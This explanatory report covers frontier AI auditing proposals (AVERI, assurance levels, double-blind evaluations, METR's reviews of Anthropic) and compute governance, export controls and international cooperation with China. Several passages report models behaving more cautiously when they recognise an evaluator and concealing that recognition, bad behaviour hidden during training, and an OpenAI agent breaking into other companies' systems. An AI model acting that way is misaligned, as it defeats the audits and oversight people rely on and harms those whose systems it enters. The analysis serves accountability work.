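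### What an audit would cover

Brundage and his co-authors define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party checking based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". An auditor verifies a company's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Brundage and his co-authors apply the term to developers whose models are at most a year behind the best, and mainly to those that keep their model weights private.

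The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- Intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, weapons development and fraud.
- Unintended system behaviour, which ranges from deleting someone's files to escaping human control.
- Information security, including the theft of model weights or user data.
- Emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm.

To test the list, the group looked at the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The only incidents it missed either did not involve frontier AI or did little harm. This suggests the list covers everyday failures well, but past incidents can't show whether it covers catastrophes that have never happened. The group deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. The list is still broader than the one Brundage and Ball proposed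 to the EU in 2024, which did not include emotional dependence.

Auditors would need access to models, records of how the company uses its computing power, minutes of safety decisions, and staff. To prevent leaks, they might work on company premises or on company laptops. The company should not be able to watch the auditors' tests, because it could then train its models to pass them. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it is withholding. The board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

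The rules on independence come largely from accounting. A lead auditor should own no shares in the company being audited, and an audit firm should not depend on one client for much of its income or sell consulting to the companies it audits. People who move between AI companies and auditors should wait out a cooling-off period first.

A company may change a model's instructions or filters within days of an audit, so each finding should name the model version and settings it depends on, and expire when they change significantly. Auditors might review a company's safety culture once or twice a year, examine each major release or incident as it happens, and use software to watch for smaller changes. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should cancel a finding.

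### The four assurance levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. To compare the levels, suppose a company has a model that only its own researchers use. The company claims to have followed its safety policy, which requires testing new models for dangerous capabilities before anyone uses them for research.

An **AAL-1 (limited assurance)** audit takes a few weeks and covers one system. The auditor can query several versions of the model, read its reasoning, turn off some safety filters and see a few internal documents. In the example, the auditor could test the model and look for glaring gaps between the policy and the company's paperwork, but would have to rely on the company's account of when researchers started using the model. The finding would go out of date quickly and reveal little about the rest of the company.

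An **AAL-2 (moderate assurance)** audit takes months. The auditor interviews staff, reads records of decisions and past incidents, samples the logs, and repeats some of the company's own tests. The auditor confirms that the model being examined is the one in use. This could establish that the company ran the required tests and followed its approval process for this model. The auditor still assumes that the sampled records are typical and that nobody is hiding anything, so a second, undisclosed model could escape notice. Some continuous monitoring would show when parts of the finding no longer hold.

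**AAL-3 (high assurance)** lasts for years. Auditors have full access to every model and may investigate anything that concerns them. They follow major training runs and safety decisions as they happen, and account for the company's computing power so that a large secret training run would leave a gap in the records. They could conclude that the company had applied its policy to all its major internal models, including any it had not disclosed. They must trust that their monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. The certification lapses automatically after a significant change.

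**AAL-4 (very high assurance)** is designed for cases where the company may be trying to cheat, as in the Volkswagen problem, and is meant to be strong enough for an international treaty. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, check the hardware for tampering and use logs that nobody can secretly alter. Outsiders could then trust the company's claim even if its managers had wanted to hide a model. Verification is continuous, so the auditors should detect a violation soon after it happens. They could still miss sabotaged chips, unknown flaws in the cryptography or a new way of cheating.

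Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 "very difficult" at best today and AAL-4 infeasible, but think that with enough investment AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million a year.

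These costs are small for a leading AI company. A bigger limitation is that both recommended levels rely on the company's good faith. Audits at either level can catch carelessness, and AAL-2 audits can catch selective reporting, but neither can reliably catch fraud by a determined company. Brundage wanted a way to reassure rivals who suspect each other of cutting corners, which would require at least AAL-3.

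### AVERI and its first pilot

Brundage calls AVERI a think tank and expects accounting firms, testing companies and start-ups to do most of the auditing. By its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Its donors include the charitable funder Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that would benefit from better information about AI risks.

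AVERI refuses money from frontier AI companies and their executives, but it accepts donations from other current and former employees. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it API credits, which pay for using their models. The credits are useful for testing, but by taking them AVERI accepts something of value from companies whose practices it wants others to judge.

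Its most ambitious proposal is for a body to oversee AI auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The new body would be a nonprofit so that it could compete for experts by paying more than a government agency. It could inspect audits, impose fines and withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and a government would approve its standards. To make it harder to capture, Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments appoint board members, many of them from outside the AI and auditing industries. Until such a body exists, Brundage expects AVERI to do some of the same work through "soft pressure".

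AVERI staff also helped write AEF-1, a first set of standards for outside evaluations of AI. It covers matters such as who the evaluators are, what limits their access and who controls publication. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed one for full audits.

In August 2026 AVERI took part in a pilot that addresses companies' fear of leaks. Evaluators normally send their questions to the company's servers, where the company could read them and train on them. The company could instead hand over the model's weights, but it almost never does. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind avoided both problems. The evaluator's questions and Google's model went into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents neither side can inspect. Both sides first approved the code that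 would run there. AVERI tested the model on unused questions from MLCommons, an industry group that builds benchmarks, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

An earlier trial in 2024 had used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined wrote the software for both that trial and the new pilot, which protected real secrets but with some gaps. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped to verify that the enclave was secure. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in a family released in 2025, which fitted on a single chip.

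Running the method adds less than 5% to the computing needed, but the legal agreements and code review take much more effort. It suits tests with secret questions, such as those about cyberattacks. It can't help an auditor find out whether managers ignored a warning, which requires interviews and internal documents. For that work, companies have to rely on older protections such as background checks, confidentiality agreements and splitting sensitive material among several auditors.

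### What METR learned from Anthropic's internal evidence

The best evidence for giving auditors non-public information comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend.

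The three METR reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

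A reader of the public report might have reached the same verdict but with more confidence in the safeguards. That difference will matter more as models improve, because limited capability will no longer be a reason for reassurance. The review was fairly light and based only on the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

METR saw much more information for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

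Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning this time, so they have to rely more on METR's word, though less on Anthropic's than before. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

### Objections to auditing

Brundage and colleagues share a common worry that audits will turn into box-ticking, with auditors checking paperwork and missing the danger. They propose setting fixed goals for an audit but letting auditors choose their own methods and widen the investigation when they find something suspicious. Auditors do not always get that freedom. After the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into other companies' systems, METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI. According to MINT Research, the scope they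 had agreed with the company excluded how the agent's behaviour arose during training.

Better audit methods may not help if a model can recognise its examiner. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but changed the apparent identity of the user. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their visible reasoning that they have recognised someone. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, wants outsiders to examine models during training as well, because bad behaviour may appear then and be hidden by the time a model is finished.

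How auditors are paid is another problem. Enron's auditors had a strong reason to keep a large client happy, and AI auditors might too. Brundage has suggested that the industry could pay into a common fund, or that "auditees can pay but not select" their auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. Any of these would make an auditor less dependent on any one company. A common fund would still leave auditors dependent on the industry, unless the law required companies to contribute.

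Auditors can also become too friendly with the people they assess. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR already lacks sufficient independence. METR acknowledges that some staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access.

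METR has criticised Anthropic despite those ties. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concerned a February 2026 report, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. This counts against the strongest version of Gyges's argument, though outsiders cannot know what a more distant auditor would have found. Embedding may also be hard to avoid. Brundage and colleagues see it as one practical route to the continuous monitoring that AAL-3 requires, and point out that American regulators embed inspectors at large banks and nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for a government, however, so the companies they inspect cannot remove them.

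There may be too few people to audit AI companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 of them, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. AI companies also offer these experts very high salaries. Brundage told Kahn that auditors could form "dream teams" from accounting firms, security testers, AI safety nonprofits and universities. Mixed teams make better use of existing experts but don't add to their number. Training academics, including graduate students, as the paper suggests, could add more, though probably not quickly.

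Finally, a company can release a model even after an auditor reports that it is dangerous. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, argues that audits only produce information, which others have to act on. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe.

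Brundage relies on the incentives in his three-part framework to make a bad audit expensive, rather than giving someone a veto over releases. He thinks requiring government approval before a release "will rarely if ever be the right approach for AI". The incentives may be enough for ordinary failures, but they work slowly, and some of the most dangerous models may never go on sale. If a model could cause a catastrophe soon after release, an audit without the power to block the release depends heavily on the company's willingness to act on the findings.

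### The Illinois law and the White House accord

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI companies. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, with support from AVERI and OpenAI. The law applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From January 2028, these developers must commission an audit every year and publish a summary.

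The law adds the outside check that Brundage found missing from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. But the audits test each company against its own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. The audits therefore cover the verification half of Brundage's definition but leave out much of the evaluation half, so a company with a poor policy could pass. The revenue threshold also excludes developers that build powerful models but sell little. Brundage and colleagues had warned about such companies, citing Safe Superintelligence as an example, because a company without customers faces no pressure from them.

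A White House accord on AI also involves independent assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out a loophole in it by asking who would audit the auditors. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work. But Brundage's version of the PCAOB is meant to address the same question. The question also applies to Illinois, where companies will hire their own auditors. Brundage and his co-authors had wanted to start replacing that arrangement by the end of 2026.

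## Computing hardware, competition with China and international cooperation

Auditors can only examine companies that have been identified, and a government can find out who might be building frontier AI by tracking the large numbers of specialised chips it runs on. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which Brundage co-wrote, explains why hardware is easier to govern than software, data or talent. Large datacentres are detectable because they use so much power. Chips are excludable because a seller can refuse to supply them, whereas anyone can copy a program. They are quantifiable because inspectors can count them and know how fast each one works. Finally, very few firms can make the best chips. Nvidia designs many of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of an essential machine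 that costs about $100 million.

In his departure essay, Brundage complained that the United States was neglecting this advantage. He wrote that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that oversees chip exports, lacked the staff and money to track chips after they left the country, and that few people had discussed what export controls should eventually achieve. He also argued that plans to give academics more computing power were too small and too late, and that they ignored the different situation of developing countries.

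He also thought public research had been slow to consider the computing power used to run models, although companies already knew that more of it could improve a model's performance. Schneider (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage*, asked him how much chips would matter if anyone could shrink a strong model to run on a few desktop computers. Brundage replied that even if everyone had the best possible model in its smallest possible form, people would still want many copies, to work on cancer and cybersecurity at once and to make thousands of attempts at each hard problem. Someone who stole a model's weights would therefore still lack the computing power to run it on the owner's scale.

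### Better algorithms and hidden chips

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed that training efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. At that rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 6,000 in two years, which would be much easier to hide.

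In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10^26 operations to train. A law with SB 1047's threshold would not cover those models.

This weakens rules that judge a model by its training run, but it weakens the broader idea of governing AI through computing power less. Amodei expects companies to spend the savings from better algorithms on training smarter models, so they will still want as many chips as they can afford. Companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, which a count of operations in one training run leaves out. It makes more sense to look at all the chips an organisation controls, as Brundage does when he asks how much of the world's computing power belongs to organisations with strong safety cases.

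Brundage suggests in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that owners of large clusters account for how they have used their chips. Inspectors would then try to reduce the unexplained remainder, or "dark compute", to an acceptable level. He gives no figure for that level, but it would have to fall as algorithms improve, because a smaller hidden cluster could then do the same damage.

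### Why Brundage expects no monopoly

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model similar to OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had fewer chips than its American rivals, and some commentators concluded that US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China were pointless. In *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, published that February, Brundage instead argued that AI able to match and then exceed people is easier and cheaper to build than almost anyone expects, so no country will keep it to itself.

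Brundage argues that an AI developer needs scale (millions to billions of dollars' worth of computing and data) and skill (dozens to hundreds of very good scientists and engineers). At OpenAI, he repeatedly saw fairly simple methods produce better models when the company scaled them up. Competitors then reached the same level, typically within months and for much less money, because they could use techniques that other researchers had published.

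R1 followed this pattern. In *AI is a Liquid, Not a Solid*, Brundage points out that OpenAI revealed very little about how o1 worked, but its announcement still prompted research projects in many countries. He also argues that AI capability comes in degrees, like an amount of liquid, so one country can't cross a threshold and keep everyone else out. A rival with worse algorithms may reach the same level by using more chips.

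China has the skill and at least some of the scale needed to develop frontier AI, and it is building its own chip industry. Brundage thinks only a war ruinous to both sides could stop it entirely. Even in second place, China would have very powerful military and economic capabilities.

The weak point in this argument is that the leader may have moved further ahead by the time a follower reaches its old position. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a huge difference in ability. Brundage accepts that the United States might pull far ahead this way. He therefore concludes only that China will have very powerful AI, not that it will equal the United States, which is still enough to support his advice.

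### Tighter controls and more cooperation

Brundage wants export controls on chips to be better enforced because, if scale matters, a country with fewer chips can do less. He told Schneider that critics confuse an imperfect policy with a counterproductive one. If a shortage of chips made companies better, he said, the United States could help its own companies by taking their chips away. DeepSeek's chief executive had said that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In the longer run, Brundage wants more precise controls, perhaps using trackers on chips, that would allow civilian uses in China while blocking military ones.

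However, Brundage and Werner (2025) say in *America First Meets Safety First* that controls are "only postponing the inevitable". They want the United States to keep competing with China but also to work with it against dangers that threaten both countries, such as engineered pathogens and AI that escapes human control. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements and set up hotlines during their decades of competition for nuclear advantage.

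Brundage and Werner also want Washington to reassure Beijing that it does not plan to use AI to undermine Communist Party rule. A frightened Chinese government might neglect safety, invade Taiwan sooner or put its resources behind a single national AI company. They thought China could build a 5- or 10-gigawatt datacentre much faster than the United States could.

It is hard to reassure China while denying it chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how an early interest in preventing anyone from misusing AI turned into a policy aimed at China. Brundage's more targeted controls would reduce this tension, but they require reliable tracking and a capable export agency. When he spoke to Schneider, the Commerce Department could barely update its rules in time for Nvidia's latest chips.

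### Amodei's case for a decisive lead

Amodei also thought R1 strengthened the case for export controls, but he hoped they could achieve much more. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and to arrive, most likely, in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, and they might use it to build still better AI and make their lead last. He doubted that China could smuggle in that many. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips worth about $1 billion, and purchases of $10 billion or $100 billion are much harder to hide.

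Brundage and Werner reject this scenario and name Amodei as a supporter of it. Amodei still holds this view. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and deny them to adversaries, gradually admitting other countries that met its standards. He gives export controls much of the credit for America's lead, and compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

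The gap between American and Chinese models in late 2026 is much less than three years. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best American models. The leading American labs have stronger models that they have not released, so the real gap may be wider. In early 2025 Amodei thought DeepSeek's base model was close to American models seven to ten months older. There is little sign that the American lead has since become decisive.

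China's shortage of hardware looks more serious. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's datacentre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two datacentres, not the countries' total capacity, but it fits Brundage's view that hardware spreads more slowly than ideas. Amodei's argument could also still hold, because extra chips could matter much more than they have so far if companies automate most of their AI research.

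Even a large lead might not be decisive in a war. James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Brundage, argues that a nuclear-armed country would remain dangerous to invade even if only its enemy had AGI. The country could use decoys, move its weapons or find other ways to deliver them. Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that a government may attack first if it believes, even wrongly, that a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

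### Concentrated or dispersed development

Brundage's questions about "grand strategy" also cover how many companies should develop frontier AI. If many do, none of them gains too much power, but there are too few safety and security experts for all of them. *The Bread and Butter Problem in AI Policy* compares this to spreading too little butter over too much bread. Merging projects or slowing them down would give each one more expert attention. Brundage is unsure that merging would help overall, because it could weaken competition or speed up AI progress enough to cancel the benefit. As a compromise, the companies could stay separate but share the work of securing datacentres.

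In his departure essay, Brundage suggested giving several countries a veto over very large uses of compute to train or run models. A single project could then employ the best safety experts without answering to only one government. He expected this to be difficult. A country that had fallen behind could use its veto to delay everyone else, and a veto would not stop a country from using chips that the others did not know about.

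He also asked whether economists could estimate a "social cost of silicon". The social cost of carbon estimates the monetary damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, and governments use it to judge whether a climate policy is worth its cost. Brundage did not propose a formula for AI. The effects of an hour of computing depend on whether it is used for, say, a new medicine or a cyberattack, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. Any average would also depend mostly on the chance of a catastrophe, about which experts disagree enormously.

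### A "CERN for AI"

In October 2024 Brundage complained that proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund and run together, were too vague to judge. He soon wrote a much more detailed one in *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a "CERN for AI"*. Under his plan, a growing group of companies and countries would combine their most advanced AI work in one civilian project. The plan has four stages, which would overlap in practice.

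The members would begin with security, developing chips that are harder to steal from or tamper with and then building large datacentres around them. American intelligence staff might regularly try to break in to test the defences. Few people would know all of the project's algorithmic secrets, so a defector could reveal only some of them. The aim is to control model weights tightly, which Brundage wants even without a merged project.

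Next, the members would work together on safety. Companies would test each other's models and use AI to automate some of the safety research. Outside scientists could study the inner workings of the best models without receiving copies. The members would also agree on how to scale AI safely, after a public debate about acceptable risk. Brundage asks, for example, whether people should accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level of capability.

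The members would wait until the third stage to pool their chips, engineers and secrets and build AI far beyond human ability, with safety tests along the way. Brundage calls this the most dangerous step if done carelessly, but thinks even a fairly reckless version might be safer than the current race.

In the last stage, the project would share the benefits. It could apply its best model to global problems and give everyone limited access to it. It could also install weaker models in secure datacentres around the world and release some weights openly. Brundage does not settle how companies would make money from this.

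Members could increase their commitments gradually. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Members could also sign agreements that take effect only when enough others have joined. Brundage wants the United States to lead, with early help from its closest allies and the countries that supply chipmaking equipment, and he thinks the group cannot put off the question of China for long. To keep power dispersed, he suggests requiring wide agreement for major decisions and letting randomly chosen people make some of them.

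Brundage admits that the project could become a slow bureaucracy, and he has no settled answer on military AI. The project might also fail as the Baruch Plan did, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. He sees more hope for AI because it began in private companies and advanced chips have few suppliers.

The plan is hard to reconcile with Brundage's claim that nobody can monopolise superhuman AI. The project can slow down for safety only if it is far ahead of everyone else, but if followers can catch up with few resources, they can catch up with the project too. He relies on the project's larger supply of chips and the division of its secrets to prevent this. He also accepts that China might eventually match the West's computing power, and that too much secrecy would make outsiders distrust the project.

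His two positions are compatible if China joins, because the most likely follower would then be part of the project. Without China, the project would be an American-led coalition trying to preserve a temporary lead, which is close to what Amodei wants. Even if China joined, each side would still need to know that the other had no secret project.

### Inspecting instead of merging

An international inspection agency would address that problem without asking rivals to merge. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. As Lawfare points out, CERN mainly does research, while the IAEA monitors whether countries keep their commitments. Countries would accept inspectors more readily than they would hand over their best engineers and secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers an inspection agency alongside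 a non-proliferation treaty and a partnership of American allies. The goal is to assure governments that nobody is secretly training unsafe frontier models.

Brundage likes the idea of an inspection agency for AI and thinks chips would be easier to monitor than nuclear material. But in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, written in June 2025 during the bombing of Iran, he argued that such an agency would not be enough. Hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran's nuclear programme, but this did not prevent the attack. Inspectors can establish that a country is breaking the rules, but other governments have to decide how to respond.

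Inspectors could probably keep track of the ten largest datacentres, but tracking the largest thousand would be much harder. They might also not notice that a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research. In nuclear policy, the "breakout time" is how long a country would need to build a weapon after deciding to do so, and the 2015 agreement with Iran aimed for about a year. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours, or even seconds. AI auditors might be fast enough to catch them, but nobody knows how well that would work.

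Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make a more basic objection in Kreps and colleagues' collection, arguing that military and civilian AI are so alike and so closely connected that inspectors could not tell them apart without seeing a country's military and economic secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to make military systems recognisably different, for example by using distinct hardware. This could help with weapons but would do little about a dangerous civilian model.

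For enforcement, Brundage suggests making access to advanced chips depend on passing inspections. Suppliers might even be able to switch chips off remotely if a country broke the rules. The agency's findings would then have some consequences, but a country that feared losing its chips would have another reason to make its own.

### Trust between rivals and the pace of progress

Rivals also need a way to show good intentions before they have a treaty. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the November 2024 US election, Brundage calls a project benign if it poses no significant danger to outsiders. Outsiders should have good reason to believe that its developers will not accidentally cause a catastrophe, are honest about risks and uses, and are not planning an attack. If the developers' plans changed, outsiders should be able to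 tell early enough to respond.

Brundage wants researchers to work out the least information needed to establish this, and governments to track compute so that nobody can run a large secret project. He also proposes paying whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose false claims. Early trials could be modeled on the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect each other's underground nuclear explosions.

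A developer has to know that its system is safe before it can prove this to a rival, and nobody yet has a reliable way to establish the safety of the most capable models. Better signals could still keep two countries with no plans to attack each other from going to war out of fear.

Brundage thinks rapid progress makes such a war more likely. The Cold War powers had years to develop hotlines and arms control, but the balance in AI can shift within weeks. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues instead that moving quickly and openly could be safer, because the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI. Her argument depends on countries being open, and a close race gives them strong reasons for secrecy.

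In his departure essay, Brundage asked for a serious discussion of how fast AI should advance, beyond the quarrel between those who want to accelerate it and those who want to pause it. The idea has since gained support inside the industry. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints a 2026 letter about being able to control the pace of progress, which 1,224 frontier lab employees signed and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. Any agreement to slow down would need a way to measure progress. Limiting training compute would not be enough, because companies could keep improving their models with better algorithms.
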